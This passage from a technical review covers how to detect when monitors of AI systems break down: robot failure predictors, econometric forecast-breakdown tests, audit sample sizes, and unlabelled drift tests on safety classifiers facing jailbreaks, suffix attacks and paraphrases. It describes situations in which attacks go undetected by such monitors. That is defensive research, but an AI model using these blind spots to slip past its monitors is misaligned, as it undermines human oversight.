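In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies directly, but applied them before deployment. Their monitor is a small neural network that takes the robot model's hidden states as input, with a threshold based on the scores of successful episodes. They recorded extra episodes with distracting objects or reworded instructions and used them to train the network, set the threshold, or both. The table shows F1 on test episodes with further changes, averaged over nine threshold settings. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST are two other robot models.

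| Robot model | No extra data | Extra training data | Extra calibration data | Both | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| $\pi_0$, real robot | 0.409 | 0.584 | 0.448 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

Extra training data helped more than extra calibration data in all four cases. The difference was largest on the real robots at the strictest of the nine settings. There, extra training data raised F1 by 0.284 and 0.143, while extra calibration data changed it by less than 0.01. For $\pi_0$ on the real robot, however, every version scored lower than a monitor that always predicts failure, because most of the test episodes failed and flagging nearly everything therefore gives a high F1.

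On a second measure, however, extra calibration data did better in three of the four cases. Rajaprakash and colleagues call this measure ROC-AUC, but it covers only the part of the curve that their threshold settings reach, so a monitor that always predicts failure scores zero instead of 0.5. A new threshold can raise the score without improving the ranking. They also write that $\pi_0$-FAST benefited more from calibration, but neither measure supports this. On balance, the results favour retraining, though each robot model had fewer than 100 real training episodes.

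### Refitting the last layer after each episode

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, keep training the monitor after deployment. A small network turns the robot model's hidden states into a vector $z$ of 130 numbers, and the score is $\theta^{\top}z$. The network stays fixed. After episode $e$, the method picks new weights $\theta$ for the last layer that minimise, apart from a small stabilising term,

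$$\sum_{k\le e}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\left(y_k-\theta^{\top}z_c\right)^2 + a\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, $n_k$ is the number of times the monitor scored that episode, and $\bar\theta$ holds the original weights. The last term keeps $\theta$ close to $\bar\theta$ while there are few outcomes to learn from. With $\rho = 0.999$, an episode's influence halves after about 700 more episodes, so the method discounts old episodes very little.

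The threshold moves only after successful episodes. With a target of 10% false alarms, it rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one. These steps balance when one success in ten raises an alarm, and the rule comes with a guarantee on the long-run false-alarm rate. In one simulated set of tasks, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8.2% and caught 94% of failures by the end of the episode. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after failures too, the monitor caught only 29%, because the threshold had adapted to the failures, as the server's moving centre had adapted to its faults.

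Simulation tests of the method used dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn grippers. Refitting the monitor raised AUROC by 0.021 to 0.050 on four of five test sets and made no clear difference on the fifth. On all five, resetting the monitor whenever a drift test fired was worse than leaving it alone. A true fixed-centre detector, which scores each episode by its distance from earlier successes, beat the refitted monitor by 0.057 on one test set and trailed it by 0.073 on another, so a fixed centre doesn't always rank episodes badly after a shift.

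The real-robot experiments used 434 recorded runs of four robot models, replayed with unannounced switches to a new task or a new model version.

| Monitor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.536 |
| Reset when a drift test fires | 0.543 |
| Reset at the true time of the switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs, every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer refitted after every run | 0.656 |

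Retraining clearly helped more than recalibration here, since a new threshold cannot change any of these figures. In simulation, recalibration controlled false alarms well. The unchanged monitor used the same threshold rule, and its false-alarm rate also stayed between 9% and 12% after a change. But on the main test set it warned of only 39% of failures before the fastest successful attempt at the task would have finished, compared with 48% for the refitted monitor. When light and objects changed together, the threshold rule let the refitted monitor's false-alarm rate rise to between 19% and 37%.

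Refitting a monitor after a switch takes time to help. In the first ten real runs after a switch, the refitted and unchanged monitors both had an AUROC of 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the refitted monitor had an AUROC of 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51. Before any switch, the refitted monitor did worse than the unchanged one (0.56 compared with 0.62), because a few new outcomes added more noise than information.

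The method also needs a steady supply of correctly recorded outcomes. On the real runs, removing half of them at random lowered AUROC by 0.060, about half of the gain from refitting, and reversing a fifth of them lowered it by 0.036. Outcomes are also lost when the monitor stops the robot, because no one can then observe whether the attempt would have failed. In simulation, this did little harm as long as half of the episodes with an alarm continued to the end, which means letting the robot carry on with attempts that the monitor predicts will fail.

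## Can a breakdown be tested for and predicted from observed errors?

Growth forecasters can compare their forecasts with outcomes, as can operators who see whether a robot finished its task. For a monitor, this requires reviewers to label a sample of cases every week. The operator can then compare the monitor's errors in use with its errors in validation, but has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

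### The surprise loss

Giacomini and Rossi start from what they call the surprise loss, the loss on a new forecast minus the average loss in the estimation sample:

$$SL_{t+1} = L_{t+1} - \bar L_t$$

They average this over $n$ forecasts and divide by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\sqrt n\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}$$

If performance hasn't changed, $t$ is roughly standard normal in large samples and exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. The test is one-sided because a smaller loss than expected is usually welcome. Giacomini and Rossi suggest a two-sided version for investors, who would have taken a larger position if they had known their forecasts would be so precise.

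Suppose a monitor missed 5% of 1,000 attacks in validation, and reviewers find that it missed 24 of 200 in use. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, the average surprise loss is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. With $\hat\sigma = 0.356$, $t$ is 2.8, which is strong evidence of a breakdown.

$\hat\sigma$ depends on how often the forecaster re-estimates the model. In the simplest case, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the new losses times a multiplier that depends on $m$, the size of the estimation sample.

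| Scheme | Estimation sample | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The first $m$ observations, used once | $1+n/m$ |
| Rolling | The latest $m$ observations before each forecast | $1-\tfrac13(n/m)^2$ if $n<m$, otherwise $\tfrac23\,m/n$ |
| Recursive | All observations so far | $1$ |

The fixed scheme suits a monitor whose weights and threshold stay the same. Its multiplier, 1.2 in the example, is above 1 because any chance error in the single baseline affects every comparison. In the rolling scheme, each new loss later enters the baseline with the opposite sign, which cancels part of the noise but also part of any real deterioration. If detection permanently worsens, an operator who compares each month's miss rate with that of the previous few months will see the change for only a few months.

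The variance must also allow for clustered losses, because fifty nearly identical attacks from one user provide less evidence than fifty independent attacks.

### Why the average surprise loss rises

Giacomini and Rossi trace the expected surprise loss to changes in the model's best-fitting parameters, other changes in the data-generating process, and the effects of estimation. For a correct linear regression with squared error and the fixed scheme, it is approximately

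$$\Delta\sigma^2 \;+\; \delta^{\top}J\,\delta \;+\; \frac{2k\sigma^2}{m}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the old noise variance, $\Delta\sigma^2$ is its increase, $\delta$ is the change in the $k$ coefficients, and $J$ contains the average products of the predictors. The 2005 version of their paper has a factor of ½ in the middle term, but a direct calculation gives 1.

Suppose the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.25, the intercept moves by 0.5, and the forecaster estimated three coefficients from 60 observations. The first two terms are 0.25 each and the third is 0.1. As in the earlier regression example, an equal change in the slope on a predictor with mean 0 and variance 1 would also add 0.25, so we can't tell from the surprise loss whether the mean moved.

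The third term measures overfitting. Fitting a model minimizes its errors on the estimation sample, so its errors on new data are larger on average even without a break. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this term. Operators of AI monitors can mostly avoid the problem by measuring the baseline error on held-out validation cases instead of the training data. The baseline will still be somewhat too low if the developers chose the monitor because it did well on those same cases.

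A breakdown doesn't always mean that the model needs changing. If only the noise has grown and the loss is symmetric, the best point forecast stays the same. It can change under an asymmetric loss, which monitors usually have, so a monitor may need a new threshold when the noise grows.

### Training on one loss and judging by another

The decomposition also has a term that disappears when the forecaster uses the same loss for estimation and evaluation. Estimation picks the parameters that minimize the expected loss, where the loss curve is flat. If the best parameters later move by a small amount $\delta$, the expected loss of the old ones rises only in proportion to $\delta^2$. A different evaluation loss is usually not flat at that point, so it changes in proportion to $\delta$.

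Much smaller breaks can cause a breakdown when the losses differ. The parameters have to move by an amount of the order of $n^{-1/4}$ to matter for the test if the losses are equal, but only $n^{-1/2}$ if they differ. With $n = 10{,}000$ forecasts, these are 0.1 and 0.01. Detecting a break half as large takes 16 times as many forecasts if the losses are equal, but only four times as many if they differ.

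Giacomini and Rossi don't discuss classifiers, but one can infer that many monitors are in the more fragile position. Developers usually train a probe on cross-entropy, which penalises it for giving the correct label a low probability, and then judge it by its errors at a threshold. For the invented monitor with a threshold of 2.326, a small rise of $\delta$ standard deviations in the benign scores adds about $0.027\,\delta$ to the false-positive rate, a linear effect.

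A one-sided test for an increase in false alarms would never detect a fall in the scores, because a linear effect depends on the direction of the shift and a fall reduces false alarms. If the operator set the threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, and judges the monitor by the same sum, a small shift common to all scores again changes the sum only in proportion to the square of the shift, because the threshold already minimises it. The inference is safest for monitors with a fixed false-positive target, like Shire and Kim's. The simple multipliers in the table also need extra terms if the losses differ and the operator keeps re-estimating the monitor.

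### Which breaks does the test detect?

Giacomini and Rossi simulated several kinds of break and compared their test with Elliott and Müller's test for unstable coefficients and with an unbiasedness test, which checks whether forecast errors average zero.

| Change in the simulated data | Result |
|---|---|
| One lasting shift in the mean | Both rivals detect it more often than the breakdown test |
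| Mean that switches every 50 periods | The breakdown test with a rolling scheme detects it most often |
| Lasting rise in the variance | Only the breakdown test detects it |
| Lasting fall in the variance | The breakdown test does not react, as intended |

For the break that Clements and Hendry consider most dangerous, averaging the errors works better than averaging the surprise losses, because squaring an error discards its sign. The breakdown test did better on a lasting shift when Giacomini and Rossi evaluated the forecasts with an asymmetric loss, as their argument about different losses implies.

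The breakdown test has an advantage when only the predictors change. In another simulation, the coefficients were constant and the predictor was the actual US unemployment rate. Elliott and Müller's test wrongly found unstable coefficients in every sample. With 150 observations for estimation and 150 for evaluation, the breakdown test raised a false alarm in 7% to 8% of samples, not far from the intended 5%. Applied to a monitor, the breakdown test would raise fewer false alarms when the mix of prompts changes but the monitor's error rate doesn't.

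The test is unreliable in small samples. In a simulation with independent data, 50 observations for estimation and 150 for evaluation, the rolling version indicated a breakdown 49% of the time although nothing had changed. The correction for overfitting reduced this to 7%.

### US inflation and the prediction of breakdowns

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, which forecasts changes in US inflation from past inflation and unemployment. The results depended on the forecast horizon and the version of the data. They tested five versions of the model, which differed in how many past values they included. With the data available at the time, and forecasts from 1993 on, the one-year forecasts had clearly broken down in all five versions (p-values of 0.002 or less), but the three-month forecasts had broken down in only one. With revised data reaching back to 1948, the one-month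 forecasts had broken down in all five, while the three-month and one-year forecasts showed no significant breakdown.

To predict breakdowns, they regress the surprise losses on variables $z_t$ that the forecaster can observe beforehand:

$$SL_{t+1} = \delta_0 + \delta_1^{\top}z_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

A breakdown is likely when the confidence interval for the predicted surprise loss lies entirely above zero. The predictors can include past surprise losses, because bad periods tend to persist.

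For inflation, they used the recent volatility of inflation and three measures of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. Volatility predicted the surprise losses best, with a negative coefficient at every horizon. Part of this relation may be automatic, because they measured volatility over 241 months, the same length as the estimation sample. When inflation has been volatile over those months, the average loss in the sample is high, and subtracting it makes the surprise loss smaller.

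The evidence for monetary policy is weaker than Giacomini and Rossi suggest. They report strong joint significance at one month and one year, but only three of the ten p-values for those horizons are below 0.05. In the regression, one-year forecasts broke down between 1979 and 1987, when Paul Volcker led the Federal Reserve, and not afterwards. This conflicts with the data from the time, which showed a breakdown after 1993.

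The overall test on the revised data missed the bad stretch under Volcker because it averaged over the whole sample. Rossi recommends the fluctuation test, which avoids this by computing a statistic in every rolling window and comparing the largest with a critical value made stricter to allow for the number of windows. Rossi used it to compare two forecasts of the pound–dollar exchange rate, one based on interest rates and one that assumed no change. Over the whole sample, their mean squared errors were almost equal, at 0.0249 and 0.0245. The rolling windows showed that the interest-rate model had been better in the mid-1980s but not since. An operator who runs an old and a new monitor side by side could compare them on audited cases in the same way.

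For a monitor, natural predictors are the language model's version, prompt length and the mix of languages, all of which the operator can observe without labels. Suppose that in past audits, the miss rate was 6 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in prompt length. If a new feature will raise typical prompt lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the operator can expect the miss rate to rise by about 6 points and retrain the monitor before launch.

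Model version is harder to use as a predictor than prompt length. An operator with 10,000 labelled prompts from three versions has plenty of data on prompt length but has seen only two updates. The next update could have quite a different effect, since false-positive rates were multiplied by anywhere from 0.06 to 15 in Shire and Kim's updates.

### Tests for the date of a break

Older tests ask whether and when the relation itself changed. The Chow test needs a candidate date. The analyst fits one regression with constant coefficients and another that lets them change on that date, with sums of squared residuals $S_0$ and $S_1$. For a change in the intercept and $T$ observations, the statistic is

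$$W = T\,\frac{S_0-S_1}{S_1}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed in 1975, doesn't require the analyst to specify the break date. The analyst re-estimates the regression before each new observation, forecasts that observation, and keeps a running sum of the standardised forecast errors. After a location shift, the sum drifts in one direction and eventually leaves a band around zero. A change in slope that leaves the means unchanged has little effect on the sum.

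Both tests assume the analyst tests only once. Someone who tests each week's new data at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In 1996 Chu, Stinchcombe and White designed a band for repeated testing that widens fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. However, the later a break occurs, the longer it takes to detect.

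Bai and Perron's method finds several breaks at unknown dates by choosing the dates that minimise the total sum of squared residuals. Three breaks in 200 observations can fall in about 1.3 million ways, but *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that the computer needs to fit at most 20,100 separate segments and can then combine the results efficiently. The paper also reports that, in simulations with correlated errors, the power of one test for a single break at an unknown date could fall to zero as the shift grew larger. A likely reason is that the test counts part of the unmodelled shift as noise.

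Indicator saturation treats the search for breaks as a variable selection problem. In the impulse version, the analyst adds one variable per observation, equal to 1 on that date and 0 on all others, to pick out single outliers. The step version uses variables that equal 1 up to a given date and 0 afterwards, so one variable can represent a lasting shift. There are as many candidate variables as observations, which is too many to estimate together. In the simplest procedure, the analyst adds half of them and notes which are significant, does the same with the other half, and then selects again from the variables that were significant in either half.

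*Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* (2015) tested this procedure on simulated samples of 100 observations with no shift. At a 1% significance level, the procedure kept about 1.3% of the step variables, or roughly one false shift per sample. It doesn't limit the number or length of shifts, so it can find one at the very end of the data. But a shift that has lasted for only one observation looks exactly like an outlier.

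### Breaks near the end of the data

An operator mainly wants to know about recent breaks, which are the hardest to find. Bai and Perron's method requires a minimum length for each segment, so it can't place a break too close to the end of the sample. Tests for a single break at an unknown date usually exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, so with 200 weeks of data they can't find a break in the last 30.

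*Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (McCracken, 2012) challenges the common view that tests for a break are useless at the start or end of a sample. In simulations with 800 observations, the intercept rose by one standard deviation of the noise shortly before the end of the sample. The table shows how often a Chow test at the true break date detected this rise. The counts in the first column follow from McCracken's formula for the break date.

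| Observations after the break | Breaks detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 16 | 98% |

A longer history hardly helps. With 3,200 observations, eight of them after the break, the figure was still 80%. Using the wrong break date, however, makes detection much less likely. In a sample of 200 with the break 17 observations before the end, the test detected 97% of breaks when the date was right but only 53% when the assumed date was six observations before the end. A test of whether the latest forecast errors average zero was even less suitable for very short periods. With about two observations after the supposed break, its false alarm rate was about 31%.

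*On the Detection of Structural Breaks* (Hall, Tavlas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tests could have detected the break in inflation after Covid. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank regarded the surge of 2021 as temporary and did not tighten policy until 2022. Hall and colleagues argue that standard tests could not have helped, because those tests don't use the information that a major shock has just occurred. They propose testing for a break from the time of the shock and repeating the test as each new figure arrives. Their simulations suggest that this would have identified the break by the end of 2020. But they developed the method with hindsight, so the result doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms after shocks that leave inflation unchanged.

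If the date of a break is unknown, the critical value for a single coefficient rises from 3.84 to roughly 8.7, because the test searches through many dates. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation with 80% probability then takes about 14 observations after the break instead of 8. Operators who know when the language model changed can use the lower critical value.

### How many labels does an audit need?

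Suppose the operator wants to notice within a week if the monitor's detection rate falls from 95% to 85%. Each week reviewers identify some real attacks, and the operator counts how many the monitor missed. The binomial distribution gives the smallest number of attacks needed to meet each pair of error rates.

| Chance of a false alarm per week | Chance of detecting the fall | Attacks needed per week | Misses that trigger the alarm |
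|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | At least 80% | 52 | 6 |
| At most 5% | At least 90% | 77 | 8 |
| At most 1% | At least 90% | 108 | 12 |

A 5% rate allows two or three false alarms a year, so the last row is more practical. The table gives numbers of attacks, so if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the last row requires about 108,000 labels a week. That would take about 43 reviewers, each reading 500 prompts a day, five days a week.

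At that base rate, the reviewers' mistakes matter more than the sample size. If they wrongly label one benign prompt in a thousand as an attack, they add about 108 false attacks, nearly all of which the monitor correctly did not flag. The apparent detection rate would then be about 48% even if the monitor worked perfectly well. Every apparent miss therefore needs a second opinion.

The calculation also assumes that the 95% is known exactly. If it was estimated from only 200 validation attacks, the true rate could easily have been 92% from the start, and at that rate the alarm would go off in about 15% of weeks without any break.

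A running sum can detect the fall from 95% to 85% detection with fewer labels than separate weekly counts. The operator adds 1.10 for every missed attack and subtracts 0.11 for every detected one, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. Each change is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at 85% detection divided by its probability at 95%. If the alarm level is set to give as few false alarms as the test in the last row of the table, the running sum detects the fall after about 80 attacks on average. Weekly batches of 108 attacks take about 120, even if the fall happens at the start of a week.

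The operator can reduce the number of labels much further by choosing which prompts to label. In the invented monitor, 92% of missed attacks but only 8% of benign prompts score within one standard deviation below the threshold. If the attacks' average score drops until detection is 85%, that band still contains 86% of the misses. Labelling the prompts in the band and the flagged prompts takes about 10,000 labels a week instead of 108,000. But labelling only these prompts would miss a collapse like the one Kramár and colleagues found in long prompts, so the operator still needs to label some low-scoring prompts, especially of kinds that were rare in validation.

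## What can be detected when no labels arrive?

Many operators can't afford weekly audits, and some have promised their customers that nobody will read the traffic, as *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes for commercial AI platforms. These operators see a monitor's decisions and perhaps its scores, but never its errors. Clements and Hendry's claim that the most harmful breaks are also the easiest to find doesn't help them, because it assumes that forecasters observe their errors.

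Without labels, a monitor's errors can't be measured, and the size of a visible change in its scores is a poor guide to how much accuracy it has lost. Suppose 1% of the invented monitor's traffic is harmful, with a mean score of 4, and the benign traffic has a mean score of 0. If the harmful mean falls to 2, detection drops from 95% to 37%, but the cumulative distribution of all scores moves by at most 0.007 at any point. If instead a new feature brings in short greetings with a mean score of −2, until they make up 30% of traffic, the distribution moves by up to 0.2, thirty times as far, but detection stays at 95%. A difference as large as the second would become significant in a standard test with about 90 old and 90 new scores, while one as large as the first would need about 80,000 of each.

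### Tests for unlabelled traffic

The simplest test keeps a sliding window of recent scores, say the last 100, and compares it with a frozen set of reference scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|$$

Because the operator repeats the comparison with every new prompt, the limit for $D$ has to be higher than in a single test. The operator can find this limit by running the test on streams in which nothing changes and noting how large $D$ gets.

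A kernel test, also called maximum mean discrepancy, works on the embeddings of the texts instead of their scores. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and then computes

$$\overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are old texts, $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, and the bars are averages over pairs. If nothing has changed, old and new texts are as similar to each other as they are among themselves, and the terms cancel on average. The test can find changes that leave the distribution of scores untouched. Many of those make no difference to a linear probe.

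Test martingales accumulate evidence as a gambler accumulates winnings. For each new case, the operator computes a p-value, roughly the share of reference cases that look at least as strange. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, let an imaginary gambler start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each case by

$$1+\varepsilon\,(p-0.5)$$

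where the gambler chooses $\varepsilon$ as −1, 0 or 1 before seeing $p$. With $\varepsilon=-1$, a bet on small p-values, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As long as nothing changes, the average multiplier is 1 and no strategy makes money on average. But if a shift made every p-value 0.1, the stake would grow by 40% each time and pass 100 after 14 cases.

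Ville's inequality limits false alarms. In a fair game, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100 still ends with 1 on average, so the stake can't reach 100 more than 1% of the time. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if the distribution hasn't changed, however often the operator checks. This limit doesn't cover alarms set off by harmless changes.

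### Four classifiers and five shifts

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the sliding-window test to four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other sets: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreak prompts from public collections, or harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. Testing each classifier on each set with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 or 200 scores gave 800 combinations.

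The test raised an alarm in all 800 streams. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as validated detections, meaning that the alarm came after the shift and the test raised no alarm in a paired stream without a shift. The other 106 failed one or both conditions. The table shows the average number of shifted prompts before a validated alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Suffixes |
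|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The shift that took longest to detect with DeBERTa was among the quickest to detect with the two large models, so an operator can't assume that detection times for one classifier will hold for another. Detection took an average of 40 prompts with windows of 100 scores and 46 with windows of 200.

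False alarms occurred in 2.0% of the unshifted 500-prompt streams for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with a million prompts a day processes the equivalent of 2,000 such streams, so at these rates it would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. The true rates may be higher, since Leong used some of the same prompts to set the limits and to count the false alarms.

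The biggest limitation is that the streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so much of the change was label shift. Even a perfect classifier would set off the test at once, because it gives harmful prompts high scores. A classifier that scored the new attacks exactly like harmless prompts would not set it off at all. As Leong acknowledges, the experiment therefore measures how fast a wave of attacks, rather than a loss of accuracy, becomes visible in the scores.

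Some of the shifts also differ from their descriptions. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts before the classifiers scored them. Between 14% and 20% of the paraphrases that Leong checked were refusals by the paraphrasing model. The registered plan had 3,600 combinations and used both the kernel test and the score test, but Leong ran the kernel test only on a subset. On that subset, it detected all 120 shifts as soon as its window was full and raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of unshifted windows, depending on the classifier.

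### False alarms on mixed traffic

Ordinary traffic is less uniform than a stream of prompts from one dataset. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and conversations of several turns, and scored them with DeBERTa. With limits set using uniform traffic, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limits using a representative sample of the mixture lowered the share to 2.6%. Leong had also removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative ones, so the real mixture would have been more varied.

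A martingale produced fewer false alarms but more misses. Leong's version multiplies the stake by $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, which is 7.5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.49 for one of 0.5. After a long quiet period, the stake would be almost zero, so Leong runs fifty martingales at a time with different starting points and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000. Ville's inequality doesn't cover this arrangement on long streams. In tests, false alarms occurred in at most 1% of streams for every classifier, without separate tuning, although those streams reused the reference scores.

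The martingale detected every shift for the two small classifiers, but only 57% to 77% of shifts for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose scores on harmless prompts vary more. When shifted prompts arrived gradually and never made up more than one in five prompts, the martingale detected 13% of the shifts for Llama Guard and 30% for ShieldGemma, while the sliding window detected 97% and 100%.

The number of reference scores mattered as much as the choice of test. In one comparison, the sliding-window test had 100 reference scores and detected 4 of 10 weak shifts, while a betting test with 500 detected all 10. Given the same 500 scores, the sliding-window test also detected all 10, and did so sooner than the betting test.

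A running sum like the one used for audits may work better than the sliding window for attacks that make up a small, steady share of traffic. In Leong's simulation, the running sum detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, whereas the sliding window needed a share of 20%. But two runs on mixed traffic gave contradictory results. The running sum raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in the other.

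### Embeddings that are too easy to separate

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt with conformal prediction. For each prompt, this method outputs a set of labels (harmful, harmless, both or neither). It leaves out any label that fits the prompt worse than the true labels fit about 90% of the calibration cases. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) is at least 90%. The classifier abstains unless the set has exactly one label.

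Coverage can fall after a shift. The standard remedy for covariate shift weights each calibration case by how much more common such inputs have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Leong estimated these weights without labels by training a logistic classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones and using its odds. The table shows the result for the paraphrased prompts.

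| Classifier | Coverage before | After the shift | After reweighting | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 300 |

The last column is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which equals the full 300 only if all the weights are the same, as they were for three classifiers. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of a few hundred points. The logistic classifier therefore gave every old case practically no chance of being new, and all the weights ended at 0.1, the minimum Leong allowed. Because the weights were equal, they had almost the same effect as no weights.

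A classifier can have high training accuracy even without a shift. When Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's old embeddings into two groups, the logistic classifier separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data but ranked held-out cases no better than chance.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, made perfect separation impossible. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 0.56 to 0.89 for Llama Guard and from 0.69 to 0.90 for ShieldGemma. The weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and the weights for both models collapsed at 128.

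The repair is less impressive than these figures suggest. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful, so reweighting the calibration cases could not show how well the label "harmful" fits harmful prompts. It could raise coverage only by loosening the threshold for including a label, which makes the sets larger. A set with both labels always contains the true one, but it makes the classifier abstain, and Leong did not measure how often it abstained.

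### Conformal methods that need outcomes

Prinster and colleagues use the same kind of weights to keep a martingale from raising alarms about harmless changes. Their system runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs and measures how far each new case lies from earlier ones. The second tracks the model's prediction errors. Once the first detects a change, the system reweights the old cases to match the new inputs. If the errors then look normal, the shift was mild. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have become too unfamiliar for reweighting to correct for the shift. An alarm from the second alone suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

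On medical spending data, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm about a shift that hadn't lowered coverage, while the weighted one did not. On three tabular datasets, the weighted martingale detected a changed relation after 116 to 190 cases on average. A method that tracked the error rate directly, with a comparable limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. Versions of the paper before the fifth left out an assumption that the theorem behind the guarantee needs, but it holds in the setting of these experiments.

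An operator without labels can run only the martingale on the inputs. This martingale raises no alarm when the relation between inputs and labels changes but the inputs don't.

Adaptive conformal inference, the basis of the moving threshold that Jadhav and colleagues use for robots, also depends on outcomes. Their threshold rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after a false alarm and falls by $\eta\alpha$ after a success without one, where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ the step size. After $N$ successes, the net movement of the threshold is

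$$\tau_N-\tau_0 = \eta N\,(\text{false-alarm rate}-\alpha)$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold above 1 can only fall and one below 0 can only rise. The net movement therefore can't exceed $1+\eta$, and the false-alarm rate must lie within $(1+\eta)/(\eta N)$ of its target. With $\eta=0.05$ this margin is $21/N$, or about 0.02 after a thousand successes, whatever shifts occur. But all 21 surplus alarms that the bound allows may come right after a shift, and the bound doesn't constrain how many failures the monitor catches.

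An operator without labels who applied this rule to all traffic would flag a constant share of prompts. That method failed in Shire and Kim's tests when attacks became more common.

### Same scores, different labels

No refinement of these tests can get around a basic limit. The joint distribution of scores and labels has two parts:

$$p(s,y) = p(s)\,p(y\mid s)$$

Unlabelled traffic provides information about $p(s)$ and none about $p(y\mid s)$, the share of cases with a given score that are harmful.

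Suppose the invented monitor processes a million prompts, of which 10,000 are attacks, and catches 9,530 of them. Then a new kind of attack replaces 10,000 of the benign prompts and gets the same scores those prompts would have had. The monitor catches about 100 of the new attacks, so its overall detection rate falls from 95% to 48%. The distribution of scores doesn't change, so a test on the scores can't detect the fall even with unlimited data.

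A kernel test might detect new attacks without labels if their embeddings differ from those of ordinary prompts. But if the company forbids a request that it used to allow, the prompts are the same as before, and no test on unlabelled traffic can show that some of them are now violations.

To turn unlabelled data into an estimate of performance, an operator has to assume that part of the old relation still holds. Under label shift, for example, the monitor's error rates are unchanged, so the share of flagged prompts reveals the share of attacks:

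$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

If the harmful scores have instead moved closer to the benign ones, the share flagged also falls, and the formula wrongly shows a drop in attacks.

### Replaying a shift on old data

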